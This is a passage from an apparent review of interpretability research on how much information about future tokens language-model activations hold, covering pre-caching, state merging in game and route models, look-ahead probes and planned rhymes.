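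They applied the same method to small, four-layer language models trained on simple children's stories. Parts of speech and grammatical relations came mostly from the direct gradient, and probes found them about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that measures how far into the story a token is. In the middle layers, the pre-cached gradient contributed more to this feature than the direct gradient.

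The myopic story models had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary ones. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found in a much larger model. Much of it may come from where Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient, so it isn't clear evidence against the idea that pre-caching matters little in small models. Wu and colleagues let errors at later positions train the matrices that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after the keys and values, so those matrices were trained only through each position's attention to itself. Their myopic models were therefore also trained less to make earlier information available to attention.

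### Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used interventions on the finished model. They took some 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it strongly, removed it at the token where it was strongest, and kept the following text fixed. If $D_j$ is the KL divergence between the original and the altered prediction at position $j$, the feature's score is

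$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i} D_j}{D_i} .$$

A high $Q$ means that removing the feature mostly affects later predictions. $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the end of training.

A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, so its effect was almost entirely on the next token, while a feature for class and method definitions in program code scored about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common among both the very low and the very high scores. Some of the highest scores may reflect the texts more than the features, because the next token in code is often so predictable that almost nothing can change the prediction.

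Rofin and colleagues then tested whether features with a high $Q$ make future tokens readable. They trained linear look-ahead maps, which use Gemma's unembedding matrix to predict a later token from an activation. They then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the main directions that each map reads from. This match correlated negatively with $Q$ for every map, up to five tokens ahead. Features that mostly affect later predictions therefore contribute less to look-ahead than features that mostly affect the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

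For average text, the result does favour breadcrumbs. The maps were trained on a broad collection of documents, and the information most useful to them was mostly information that also helps predict the next token. But the result doesn't show that pre-cached features are absent or unused. A feature gets a high $Q$ because removing it changes later predictions. A feature for class definitions may be very useful to attention heads later in the file without indicating any particular token three or four positions ahead, so a linear look-ahead map would have little use for it. Features that matter only in rare contexts also have little weight in a map trained to minimise average error.

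*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested for pre-caching by removing everything at a position except the components behind its current prediction. If the removed components held information for later tokens, this should hurt later predictions more than keeping only a random set of components. The damage to later predictions was almost the same in both cases, at distances from 16 to 512 tokens. But if both sets are small, keeping only the random set also removes most of whatever the model had stored for later tokens, so this result can't rule out pre-caching.

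### How breadcrumbs can keep equal predictions apart

Even if most information about later tokens consists of breadcrumbs, which serve the next prediction, next-token distances can miss it, because a model can reach the same prediction from different intermediate results. In the Zero-One-Random process, the probability that the next token is 0 is $P(S_0) + \tfrac12 P(S_R)$, which is 1/2 after both "01" and "10". Suppose a transformer computes $P(S_0)$ and $P(S_R)$ in a middle layer and combines them in a later one. The two values are 0 and 1 after "01", and 1/2 and 0 after "10". Both help with the next prediction, so the model can learn to compute them from the direct gradient alone. The middle-layer activations then differ between the two texts, and an attention head at the next position can read this difference, on which the later tokens depend.

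In the middle layer, a change to $P(S_0)$ or $P(S_R)$ alone would change a next-token distance. The difference between these two texts doesn't, because $P(S_0)$ falls by exactly half as much as $P(S_R)$ rises, which leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. States that give the same next-token probabilities can therefore remain distinct without any pre-caching.

However, the direct gradient gives the model no reason to keep such a difference. If the model reaches 1/2 without computing the two numbers separately, its prediction at that position is just as good. Only the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient then favour keeping the states apart, and these can be weaker. In a transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained on the board game Othello, for example, probes recovered the state of a square less accurately when it didn't affect the legal next moves.

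## When do models merge states that allow the same next tokens?

Trained models often blur the difference between states that allow the same next tokens, especially if that difference rarely mattered in the training data. The clearest evidence comes from street maps and board games, because their rules determine exactly which moves each state allows. Two states may allow the same moves but with different probabilities. They are next-token-equivalent only if the probabilities match too, for example when the moves in every training game are chosen at random from the legal ones.

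Merging is usually a matter of degree. Picozzi cites a result that, under mild conditions, a transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations. Researchers therefore look for weaker signs of merging, such as a model accepting the same continuations after both states, generalising from one to the other, or producing activations for them that a probe cannot reliably distinguish.

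### States that differ only many moves later

A common test of whether a model has learned a game's rules is whether its most likely next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses cumulative Connect-4 to show that this test can reveal very little. In this game, two players drop disks into the seven columns of a grid until it is full, and each token is the number of the chosen column. The state is the number of disks in each column, and any column with space left is a legal move. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves, has no information about the board. Yet on a grid with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because few states have a full column.

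Suppose instead that the grid has six rows. Column 1 holds two disks on one board and three on another, and all other columns are empty. Both boards allow the same seven moves. Both also allow three more disks in column 1, but only the first board allows a fourth. The shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other is therefore 1, 1, 1, 1.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that some such sequence exists for any two states that a system of rules needs to distinguish. Let $L(q)$ be the set of legal continuations from state $q$. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the sequences that are legal from the first but not the second, and that stop as soon as the difference appears:

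$$\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k\in L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2) \;:\; a_1\dots a_j\in L(q_1)\cap L(q_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\}.$$

For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves, but about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards.

If a model allowed exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, it would also allow exactly the legal longer continuations, because a continuation is a series of next tokens. But a test that averages over states can miss errors that occur in only a few of them.

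### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 0.01. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Its precision is the share of the model's own boundary that agrees with the rules. A model that merges the two states accepts the same continuations after both sequences, so its recall is zero. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, and the model fails if it accepts some sampled continuation after one but not after the other.

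They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as north or east, so the state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games.

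| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, generated games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three route models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, so the usual test would not have separated them.

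The low recall of the shortest-route models could come from merging states, but recall also falls if a model rejects a legal continuation after both sequences. A model trained only on shortest routes would probably give a pointless turn less than a 1% probability, and a model trained on expert Othello games would probably give a low probability to a legal but terrible move. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect what drivers and players tend to do. A linear probe on the last layer of the shortest-route model also identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy, so the model retained more information about its location than a recall of 0.20 might suggest.

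In a second experiment, which does not use the probability threshold, Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns that the models chose with random legal turns and let the models continue. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-route model but stayed at 99% for the random-walk model, and was still 97% for the random-walk model when half of its turns were random. In Othello, the same change reduced the share of valid games from 100% to 66% for the championship model and to 99% for the other. The shortest-route and championship models therefore fail in states that were rare in their training data, whether or not they confuse those states with others.

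Variety in the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The random-walk model trained on 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-route model on only 120 million. But the model trained with altered distances had a recall of only 0.24, even though it trained on 1.7 billion tokens and had as many parameters as the random-walk model.

The random-walk model makes the opposite error from merging, accepting different continuations half the time after two routes that lead to the same state. Its compression precision is perfect for single-token continuations, so this error, too, appears only with longer continuations. Its perfect distinction recall is limited evidence that its activations separate states early, because a transformer can attend to the whole route again and distinguish two states only when the difference becomes relevant.

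### Boards with the same legal moves

The tests above measure which continuations a model accepts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how a model generalises. The researchers took models trained to predict Othello moves and gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions for other boards, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. Because the labels are random, a model that often makes the same prediction for two boards is treating them as similar. The resulting score is 1 in the ideal case and 0 for a model that always makes the same prediction for different boards.

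The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. All five architectures tested, including recurrent networks and state-space models, showed a significant gap in the same direction.

They found a smaller gap in a simpler task, where a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Moves in the training sequences are drawn uniformly from the legal ones. All three moves are legal at the three middle positions, so these positions have exactly the same next-token distribution. The transformer scored 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for pairs with different legal moves.

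Part of these gaps may come from other similarities between the states. On the line, the middle positions are also close together, at an average of 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for all other pairs, counting each pair once. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also have more squares in common than other pairs, and a network could group them for that reason alone.

The same caution applies to a related experiment. The team fine-tuned Mamba, a state-space model, to output the full Othello board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. A board with only a few wrong squares will sometimes have the right legal moves by chance, but we would expect this result if the model mainly tracked the squares that determine which moves are legal.

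Next-token training made the transformer treat different boards more alike. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled examples, the trained model scored 0.624 for telling boards apart, over all pairs of different boards, while an untrained transformer scored 0.843. Yet the trained model had plenty of information about the board: when both learned to predict which player had more pieces, it was 96% accurate and the untrained one 75%. With 500 labelled examples, the trained model's score for telling boards apart also rose to 0.853. The model thus groups boards partly by default when it has little data, and the grouping doesn't mean that its activations lack the differences between them.

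### Squares that don't affect the next move

In Othello, a player captures the opponent's pieces by trapping a line of them between a new piece and an existing one, and the captured pieces change colour. A square's colour may have no effect on the legal moves now but determine a capture several moves later. Rofin and colleagues used this to test whether next-token training favours some squares over others. They trained a six-layer transformer on random games and fitted linear probes for the state of each square. They then divided the occupied squares into those where changing the colour would alter the current legal moves and those where it would not.

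In every layer, the probes did better on the squares that affect the legal moves, and the gap grew with depth. This matches the Random-Random-XOR transformer, whose final layer didn't linearly represent the full belief state on its own. Squares that don't affect the legal moves might also be harder to track for other reasons, so we can't tell from the gap alone what caused it.

To find the cause, Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts and measured how much each part helped form the features that the probes read. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in arbitrary units, and a positive value means that the part helped.

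| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the legal moves, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learns these squares, mostly through the shared part, because the same weights track a square on the many boards where it matters and on those where it doesn't. Pre-caching contributes less. When the team blocked pre-caching with myopic training, probes recovered the board much less well, but that model was also worse at predicting moves.

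Rofin and colleagues conclude that the direct gradient causes models to group states by their legal moves. Their evidence fits this explanation, but it comes from probes and a single training run, and they computed the parts of the gradient for only 16 central squares, at every fourth move. The grouping they set out to explain was found in other models, after fine-tuning.

### Collapse in the final layer

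Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, offer a theory in which training pushes contexts together if the same set of tokens can follow them, even if those tokens have different frequencies. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If a token never follows a context in the training data, the model can therefore always reduce its loss a little by lowering that token's logit further relative to the others. The logits for a context approach the form

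$$z \approx z^{\text{freq}} + R\, z^{\text{set}}, \qquad R\to\infty,$$

where $z^{\text{freq}}$ sets the relative frequencies of the tokens that do occur and $z^{\text{set}}$ depends only on which tokens occur. As $R$ grows, the second part dominates. The final activations of two contexts with the same possible next tokens then point in nearly the same direction, and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

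However, the predictions stay different. Suppose only "night" and "rain" ever follow two contexts, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the first context and 0.5 each after the second. A third token never follows either context. If the logits are $(R+1.1,\, R-1.1,\, -2R)$ for the first context and $(R,\, R,\, -2R)$ for the second, their cosine similarity is 0.84 for $R=1$ and 0.998 for $R=10$. At $R=10$, a cosine comparison would therefore almost merge the contexts, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is still about 0.37.

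The theory applies only to the final layer. It assumes that the activation has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss on the training data is as low as possible. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the main predictions on a four-layer transformer with 128 entries per activation, a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories. Large language models are far from meeting these conditions. Their vocabularies usually have far more tokens than an activation has entries, and most long contexts in a real corpus occur only once, so the data contain only one of the possible next tokens for each. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction (2025)* builds on the theory to explain how concepts can emerge from which words follow which contexts.

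The analysis also assumes that training can freely adjust each context's final activation vector. This leaves out shared weights and attention from later positions, which led Rofin and colleagues' model to keep information about the irrelevant squares. The analysis therefore gives no reason to expect the same collapse in the middle layers.

### Training on the next activation

A different training objective can give a model a direct reason to keep states apart. In next-latent prediction, which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, introduced, the transformer still learns to predict the next token. A small additional network $f$ also learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token:

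$$h_{t+1} \approx f(h_t, w_{t+1}).$$

The error in this prediction also trains the transformer, so $h_t$ comes to include the information $f$ needs to predict $h_{t+1}$. Training treats the target $h_{t+1}$ as a constant so that the transformer can't lower the error by making all its activations alike.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the output head predicts the next token perfectly and $f$ predicts the next activation perfectly, $h_t$ contains everything that the text so far reveals about the future. The output head uses $h_t$ to give the probabilities of the next token, and $f$ gives the activation that would follow each possible token. Applying the output head to that activation gives the probabilities of the token after it. Repeating these steps gives the probability of any continuation, so $h_t$ is enough to compute it.

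For example, a model trained only on next tokens could give "01" and "10" in the Zero-One-Random process the same final activation. But after another 0, the correct predictions for the two sequences differ, so their next activations must differ too. Since $f$ receives the same token for both, it can predict both next activations only if the current activations differ.

In a large language model, this conflicts with the other objective, because equal next-token probabilities normally require equal final activations. So the model can't make both predictions perfectly when the data contain next-token-equivalent states with different futures. It could still come close, for instance by storing the difference in slight changes to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

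Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, gives a weaker guarantee. With a horizon of three tokens, it doesn't directly train the model to separate the two Connect-4 boards that differ only at the fourth move. A longer horizon doesn't always help. In Random-Random-XOR, the start of a triple and the state after its first bit give the same probabilities for each future token taken by itself, so a model that predicts each future token separately could merge them at any horizon. The small network in next-latent prediction avoids this problem because it takes the actual next token as input at each step.

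The Belief State Transformer also trains activations to summarise the past, but it needs a second transformer to do so, which takes more compute. Teoh and colleagues report that next-latent prediction improved accuracy and planning, and made representations more compact, compared with standard training and other baselines. Their theorem doesn't guarantee compactness, because an activation that stored the entire text would also satisfy it. Applied to the taxi experiments, the theorem rules out merging different states but doesn't ensure that the model treats two routes to the same state alike.

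### What decides between keeping and merging

Whether a model merges two such states appears to depend mostly on how often the difference between them affects predictions in the training data. Random walks and generated Othello games put a model in many different states and continue in many different ways, so a model that confuses two states soon makes a large prediction error. Such errors are rarer in training on expert games or shortest routes. A model can store a difference at a position where it doesn't matter, provided that the same weights use it elsewhere, as with the Othello squares.

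Whether a model merges states probably also depends on whether it can recover the difference between them later. A transformer can do so by attending to earlier tokens, but a recurrent network can't. On the line with five positions, the transformer distinguished positions least well of the five architectures, scoring 0.68, while the recurrent and state-space models scored 0.80 to 0.92. But the pattern didn't hold for Othello, where the transformer scored 0.62 and an LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.61.

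Recovering information from earlier tokens takes more computation when the model has to combine many of them than when a single token contains the answer. An Othello board depends on every move so far, so a transformer avoids a lot of work by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing the board from the moves each time. In the couplet, the word "fright" alone determines the rhyme, which may be why Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B relied so little on the activation at the line break.

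## How many tokens ahead can be read from one hidden state?

Researchers can often read the token after next from a single activation of a large language model. On ordinary text, simple linear probes stop being useful about eight tokens ahead, while the topic of the coming text can be read from further away. These results show only that the information can be decoded. Few of the experiments measure how much of it could be inferred from the next-token prediction alone.

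### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for later tokens in the activations of the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The next token is "New", so they asked whether the activation at "in" also contains "York" and "City".

They tried two kinds of decoder. The first is a linear map $f$. In one version it turns the activation directly into logits for a later token. In the other it predicts the final-layer activation at a later position,

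$$f(h_t^{\ell}) \approx h_{t+n}^{L},$$

and GPT-J's own unembedding matrix turns the result into a prediction. With $n=1$, this gives the token after next. The look-ahead maps that Rofin and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 are a variant of this method.

The second kind of decoder patches the activation into an unrelated text. Pal and colleagues ran GPT-J on a neutral prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced its last activation at one layer with the one from the sentence about Madison Square Garden. If GPT-J then predicts "New York City", that information came from the patched activation. They also tried a learned prompt, made of ten vectors instead of words. They trained these vectors separately for each layer so that the patched model's prediction of the token after next matched the original one.

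The test used 1,000 positions in the Pile, a large text collection, and included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. A decoder's prediction counted as correct if its top token matched GPT-J's top token in the original text. At its best layer, the learned prompt had an accuracy above 48%, compared with about 25% for the linear maps and about 20% for the neutral prompts at the same layer. A bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, scored 20.1% for the token after next.

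The learned prompt worked best at layer 14, in the middle of the network, whereas decoding the next token worked best at the last layer. This fits the argument that a final activation contains only the next-token prediction. Accuracy for the token after next rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Very confident predictions are common inside fixed phrases, where one token largely determines the following ones.

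For names that span several tokens, accuracy fell surprisingly little with distance, from 44% two tokens ahead to 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead. However, the patched model also received the tokens in between. When it predicted "City", its input already included "New York", so these figures don't measure what the activation contains on its own.

To predict the token after next, the patched model reads the activation and the word "New", while the bigram model reads only "New". The gap between 20% and 48% therefore suggests that the activation contributed information beyond the identity of the next token. It doesn't show that this information was missing from the full next-token distribution, which also includes the probabilities of thousands of other tokens.

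### Longer distances

Ma and Rui trained linear probes on ordinary text as a control for their couplets. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, in every layer of the three models they compared. These probes were trained on completions of only 1,000 texts, so a probe with more data might predict further ahead. But the same kind of probe did much better on rhyme words, which were also about eight tokens away, so how far ahead a probe can predict depends on what the text requires.

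To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs information about the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a Future Lens-style map at this point and finds that late-layer activations predict that word. This is a clear case of breadcrumbs, because information about the later word helps with the current prediction.

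Training can also increase how many tokens ahead can be read. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with several objectives that reward look-ahead, then fitted linear probes to the final-layer activations. Later tokens were generally easier to read than in a model trained only to predict the next token, but next-token prediction tended to get worse. The decline was smallest for their own method, in which a small extra network predicts the model's middle-layer activations a few positions ahead.

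We would expect this kind of trade-off at the final layer, where a model can store more about later tokens only by changing its next-token probabilities. For the same reason, any information about later tokens that these probes found is already contained in the full next-token distribution.

### Paragraphs and stories

Exact tokens are hard to predict, but an activation may contain the gist of what follows without the wording. ParaScopes are two methods for decoding a whole upcoming paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. The continuation method gives the model a text containing only the blank line, inserts the saved activations there and lets the model write. The other method maps the activations to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which SONAR, a separate network for compressing and restoring short passages, decodes into text.

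The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini compared each decoded paragraph with the one Llama had originally written. The table shows how often the two paragraphs were at least in a similar field and how often they shared at least some basic details.

| What the decoder received | Similar field | Some shared details |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, continuation method | 52.5% | 52.3% |
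| Activations, SONAR method | 83.2% | 59.2% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 62.2% | 54.9% |

Llama wrote something in a similar field 5% of the time with no information and 99% of the time with the full preceding text. The activations were about as informative as five revealed tokens. This doesn't mean that Llama had planned five tokens ahead. Five tokens can reveal a lot when a section opens with a heading such as "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". A text about soup will also probably stay on soup, so activations that contained only the topic so far would score well too.

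A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-9B-it dealt with this problem by asking for two paragraphs on different topics, without naming either topic in the text. Activations at and after the blank line produced text related to the second topic, while earlier activations produced almost none. The model therefore switched topics internally at the blank line. But neither method reads a single activation, and the continuation method inserts activations from every layer, including the last, so the decoded paragraph also starts from the original next-token prediction.

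Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested whether activations predict a story's upcoming events better than the text so far does. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another model then marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of an event, linear probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the overall frequency of each type did. Jung and colleagues also trained probes on a separate model's embeddings of the preceding text. The activation probes did significantly better than probes on both main kinds of text embedding only for the next event. Most of the longer look-ahead could therefore come from general features of the story so far, such as how much its characters interact.

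### Grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured look-ahead without training a probe to predict later tokens. They trained small transformers on several tasks. For each prompt, a compression network reduced the activations at all positions and all layers but the last to a single code from a fixed list. A second network did the same for the final-layer activation behind each token of the model's output. They then counted how often each prompt code $a$ occurred together with each output code $b$, and computed the mutual information

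$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

This measure is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one code better predicts the other. Because compression discards information, values were compared only within the same experiment.

In sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt code contained the most information about the first output token and only about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later. In path-finding, the model reads a shuffled list of connections between nodes and has to write a path from a start node to a goal. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt code contained more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. For paths with four intermediate nodes, the information stayed comparatively high along the whole path.

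Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When an ordinarily trained model wrote one correct path, the prompt code contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, where the model solved only 60% of the problems, the ratio was 1.45. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

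The path-finding results are hard to explain by the next-token prediction alone. The graphs are random, so predicting that the first node is 11 gives no hint that the second is 8 without knowing the connections. But the prompt code summarises every position, including the one where the connection between 11 and 8 appears, so the experiment doesn't show that any single activation contains the second node.

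### What the next token already gives away

To find out whether an activation $h_t$ contains more about a later token $W_{t+k}$ than the next-token prediction does, we have to subtract what the full next-token distribution $p_t$ already gives us:

$$I(W_{t+k};\, h_t \mid p_t) = H(W_{t+k}\mid p_t) - H(W_{t+k}\mid p_t, h_t).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all texts continue with "New York" and the other half with "Los Angeles". A probe that always predicts the second word correctly extracts one bit, but $p_t$ supplies the same bit, so the difference is zero. Now suppose the next token in the couplets is always "and", while the rhyme is "night" half the time and "rain" the other half. If the activation distinguishes the two rhymes, it contains one bit that $p_t$ doesn't.

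The quantity can also lie in between. In the Zero-One-Random process, the texts "01" and "10" are equally common and give the same next-token distribution. The token after next is 0 with probability 1 after "01" and 1/4 after "10". An activation that distinguishes the two texts therefore provides about 0.55 bits of information about that token beyond what the next-token prediction provides.

A test of one later token at a time can still miss something. In Random-Random-XOR, for example, the first bit of a triple doesn't help to predict the XOR until we also know the second bit. To count such cases, we have to condition on the tokens in between as well. For text that the model generates by sampling, the total over $K$ tokens is

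$$I(W_{t+1},\dots,W_{t+K};\, h_t\mid p_t) = \sum_{k=2}^{K} I(W_{t+k};\, h_t \mid p_t, W_{t+1},\dots,W_{t+k-1}).$$

The sum starts at 2 because the activation can't predict the next token better than $p_t$ does. Pal and colleagues came fairly close to measuring one of these terms when they gave the patched model the tokens in between, but their comparison accounted for only the next token itself, not its whole distribution.

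### A test on matched pairs

A researcher could test this with pairs of texts that have nearly the same next-token distribution but different likely continuations, such as couplets that end in "fright" and "pain". The probe would receive a middle-layer activation from one of the texts and choose between the two continuations. If the distributions match exactly, a decoder that sees only the next-token prediction can't exceed 50% accuracy.

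The matching has to cover unlikely tokens as well as likely ones, because the KL divergence barely changes when the probabilities of unlikely tokens change. A second probe could be trained on the full list of log-probabilities to check that its accuracy stays near 50%. All versions of the same text should also go into the same set, whether training or test, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a text it has seen.

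No one appears to have published such a test with a large language model. The nearest experiment is in Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for paths that a model could have taken but did not. Sion built pairs of artificial environments. The model makes the same choice in both environments of a pair, but which of two unchosen options leads further differs between them. Each option's vector, as given to the probe, is bit-for-bit identical in both environments. A decoder given only the choice and these vectors must therefore give the same answer for both, so it can't score above 50%.

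The probe scored 52.1%, not significantly better than chance ($p = 0.18$), although it had passed its positive controls. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations. The experiment also controls only for the model's choice. Two environments can lead to the same choice with different probabilities, so even a positive result might have come from the next-token distribution.

Sion's work also showed that the chance of getting both members of a matched pair right depends on how a probe guesses. A probe that guesses at random on each text gets both right a quarter of the time, but one that always gives the two texts opposite answers, and assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. Sion therefore scored each environment separately and treated related environments as one unit in the significance test.

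### What the decoder contributes

A decoder can also use knowledge from its own training. If "York" often follows "New" in its training data, it learns to predict "York" from "New", whether or not the language model has represented "York" yet. In an earlier version of Sion's experiment, a probe could identify the chosen option and then infer the unchosen one by elimination.

The learned prompt in Future Lens is an extreme case, because the decoder includes GPT-J itself. Suppose the middle-layer activation at "in" contains only the landmark and the fact that a location should follow. The layers above could then compute "New York City" from what GPT-J has learned about the world, even though the activation didn't contain those tokens. That may explain much of the gap between the linear maps and the learned prompt. Pal and colleagues similarly conclude that a linear decoder may be unable to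 recover the rest of a long word without the model's own parameters.

Control tasks can detect some of these shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will produce the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any connection between the labels and individual questions.

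The same idea would work for look-ahead. A researcher could shuffle the later tokens among texts with the same next token, train a control probe on the shuffled data, and compare it with a probe trained on the original data. Both could learn that "York" often follows "New", but only the probe trained on the original data could use anything else the activation contains.

### If every activation identifies its prompt

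There is a more basic difficulty with asking how far ahead an activation can be decoded. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they consider

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

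where $r$ is the final activation at the last token. If every component of the network is smooth enough, $D$ is a real-analytic function, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which $D$ isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore avoid such collisions with probability 1, and they show that any finite number of ordinary gradient steps preserves this.

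They also looked for collisions in six trained models. They tested about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small. It uses the activations at every position of a layer and recovers the text one token at a time. Recovery from the last position's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

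If activations identify the prompt, a sufficiently powerful decoder could in principle take one from any layer, reconstruct the prompt, run the language model on it, and obtain the probabilities of every later token. A probe's failure to predict eight tokens ahead would then reflect the limits of the probe.

If the unembedding matrix has full rank and the final normalisation doesn't merge any activations, the exact next-token distribution $p_t$ determines the final activation and therefore, by the theorem, the prompt. With unlimited precision, the conditional measure $I(W_{t+k}; h_t \mid p_t)$ would then be zero for every activation, because $p_t$ would already contain everything the activation carries about the future. Exactly matched pairs would also almost never exist in a large language model. In practice, inversion networks recover only some prompts from a next-token distribution, and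 computers store the probabilities with limited precision.

A useful measure therefore has to limit the decoder. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a fixed set of decoders, such as linear ones. The accessible information beyond the next-token prediction is then the improvement in the best achievable loss:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(W_{t+k}\mid p_t)\big] \;-\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(W_{t+k}\mid p_t, h_t)\big].$$

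The result depends on $\mathcal{F}$ and on how the decoder receives $p_t$. For example, the linear probes of Fedzechkina and colleagues could recover an object's colour from a few dozen logits but barely from the top two. Linear decoders are a reasonable choice for middle layers, because attention heads also apply linear maps to the normalised activations to compute keys and values.

Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model writes. Jung and colleagues took the probe direction for events that change a relationship and added it to the activations at every step while a model wrote a story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended but made the stories somewhat worse. The same procedure gave no comparable control in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probes could predict the next event about as well in that model.

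## Do language models hold plans and running counts before the output shows them?

Several language models hold information about a coming rhyme or the length of a line many tokens before it shows in their output, and interventions confirm that they use it. Its location differs between models, and the open models tested so far rarely use it to prepare a whole line in advance.

Rhyming couplets suit this question because a model can settle on a rhyme before its next-token prediction depends on it. A comma or a line break follows the first line whether it ends in "fright" or "pain", and second lines that end in many different rhymes can start with the same word.

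### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word, so the team could trace which concepts contributed to an output token.

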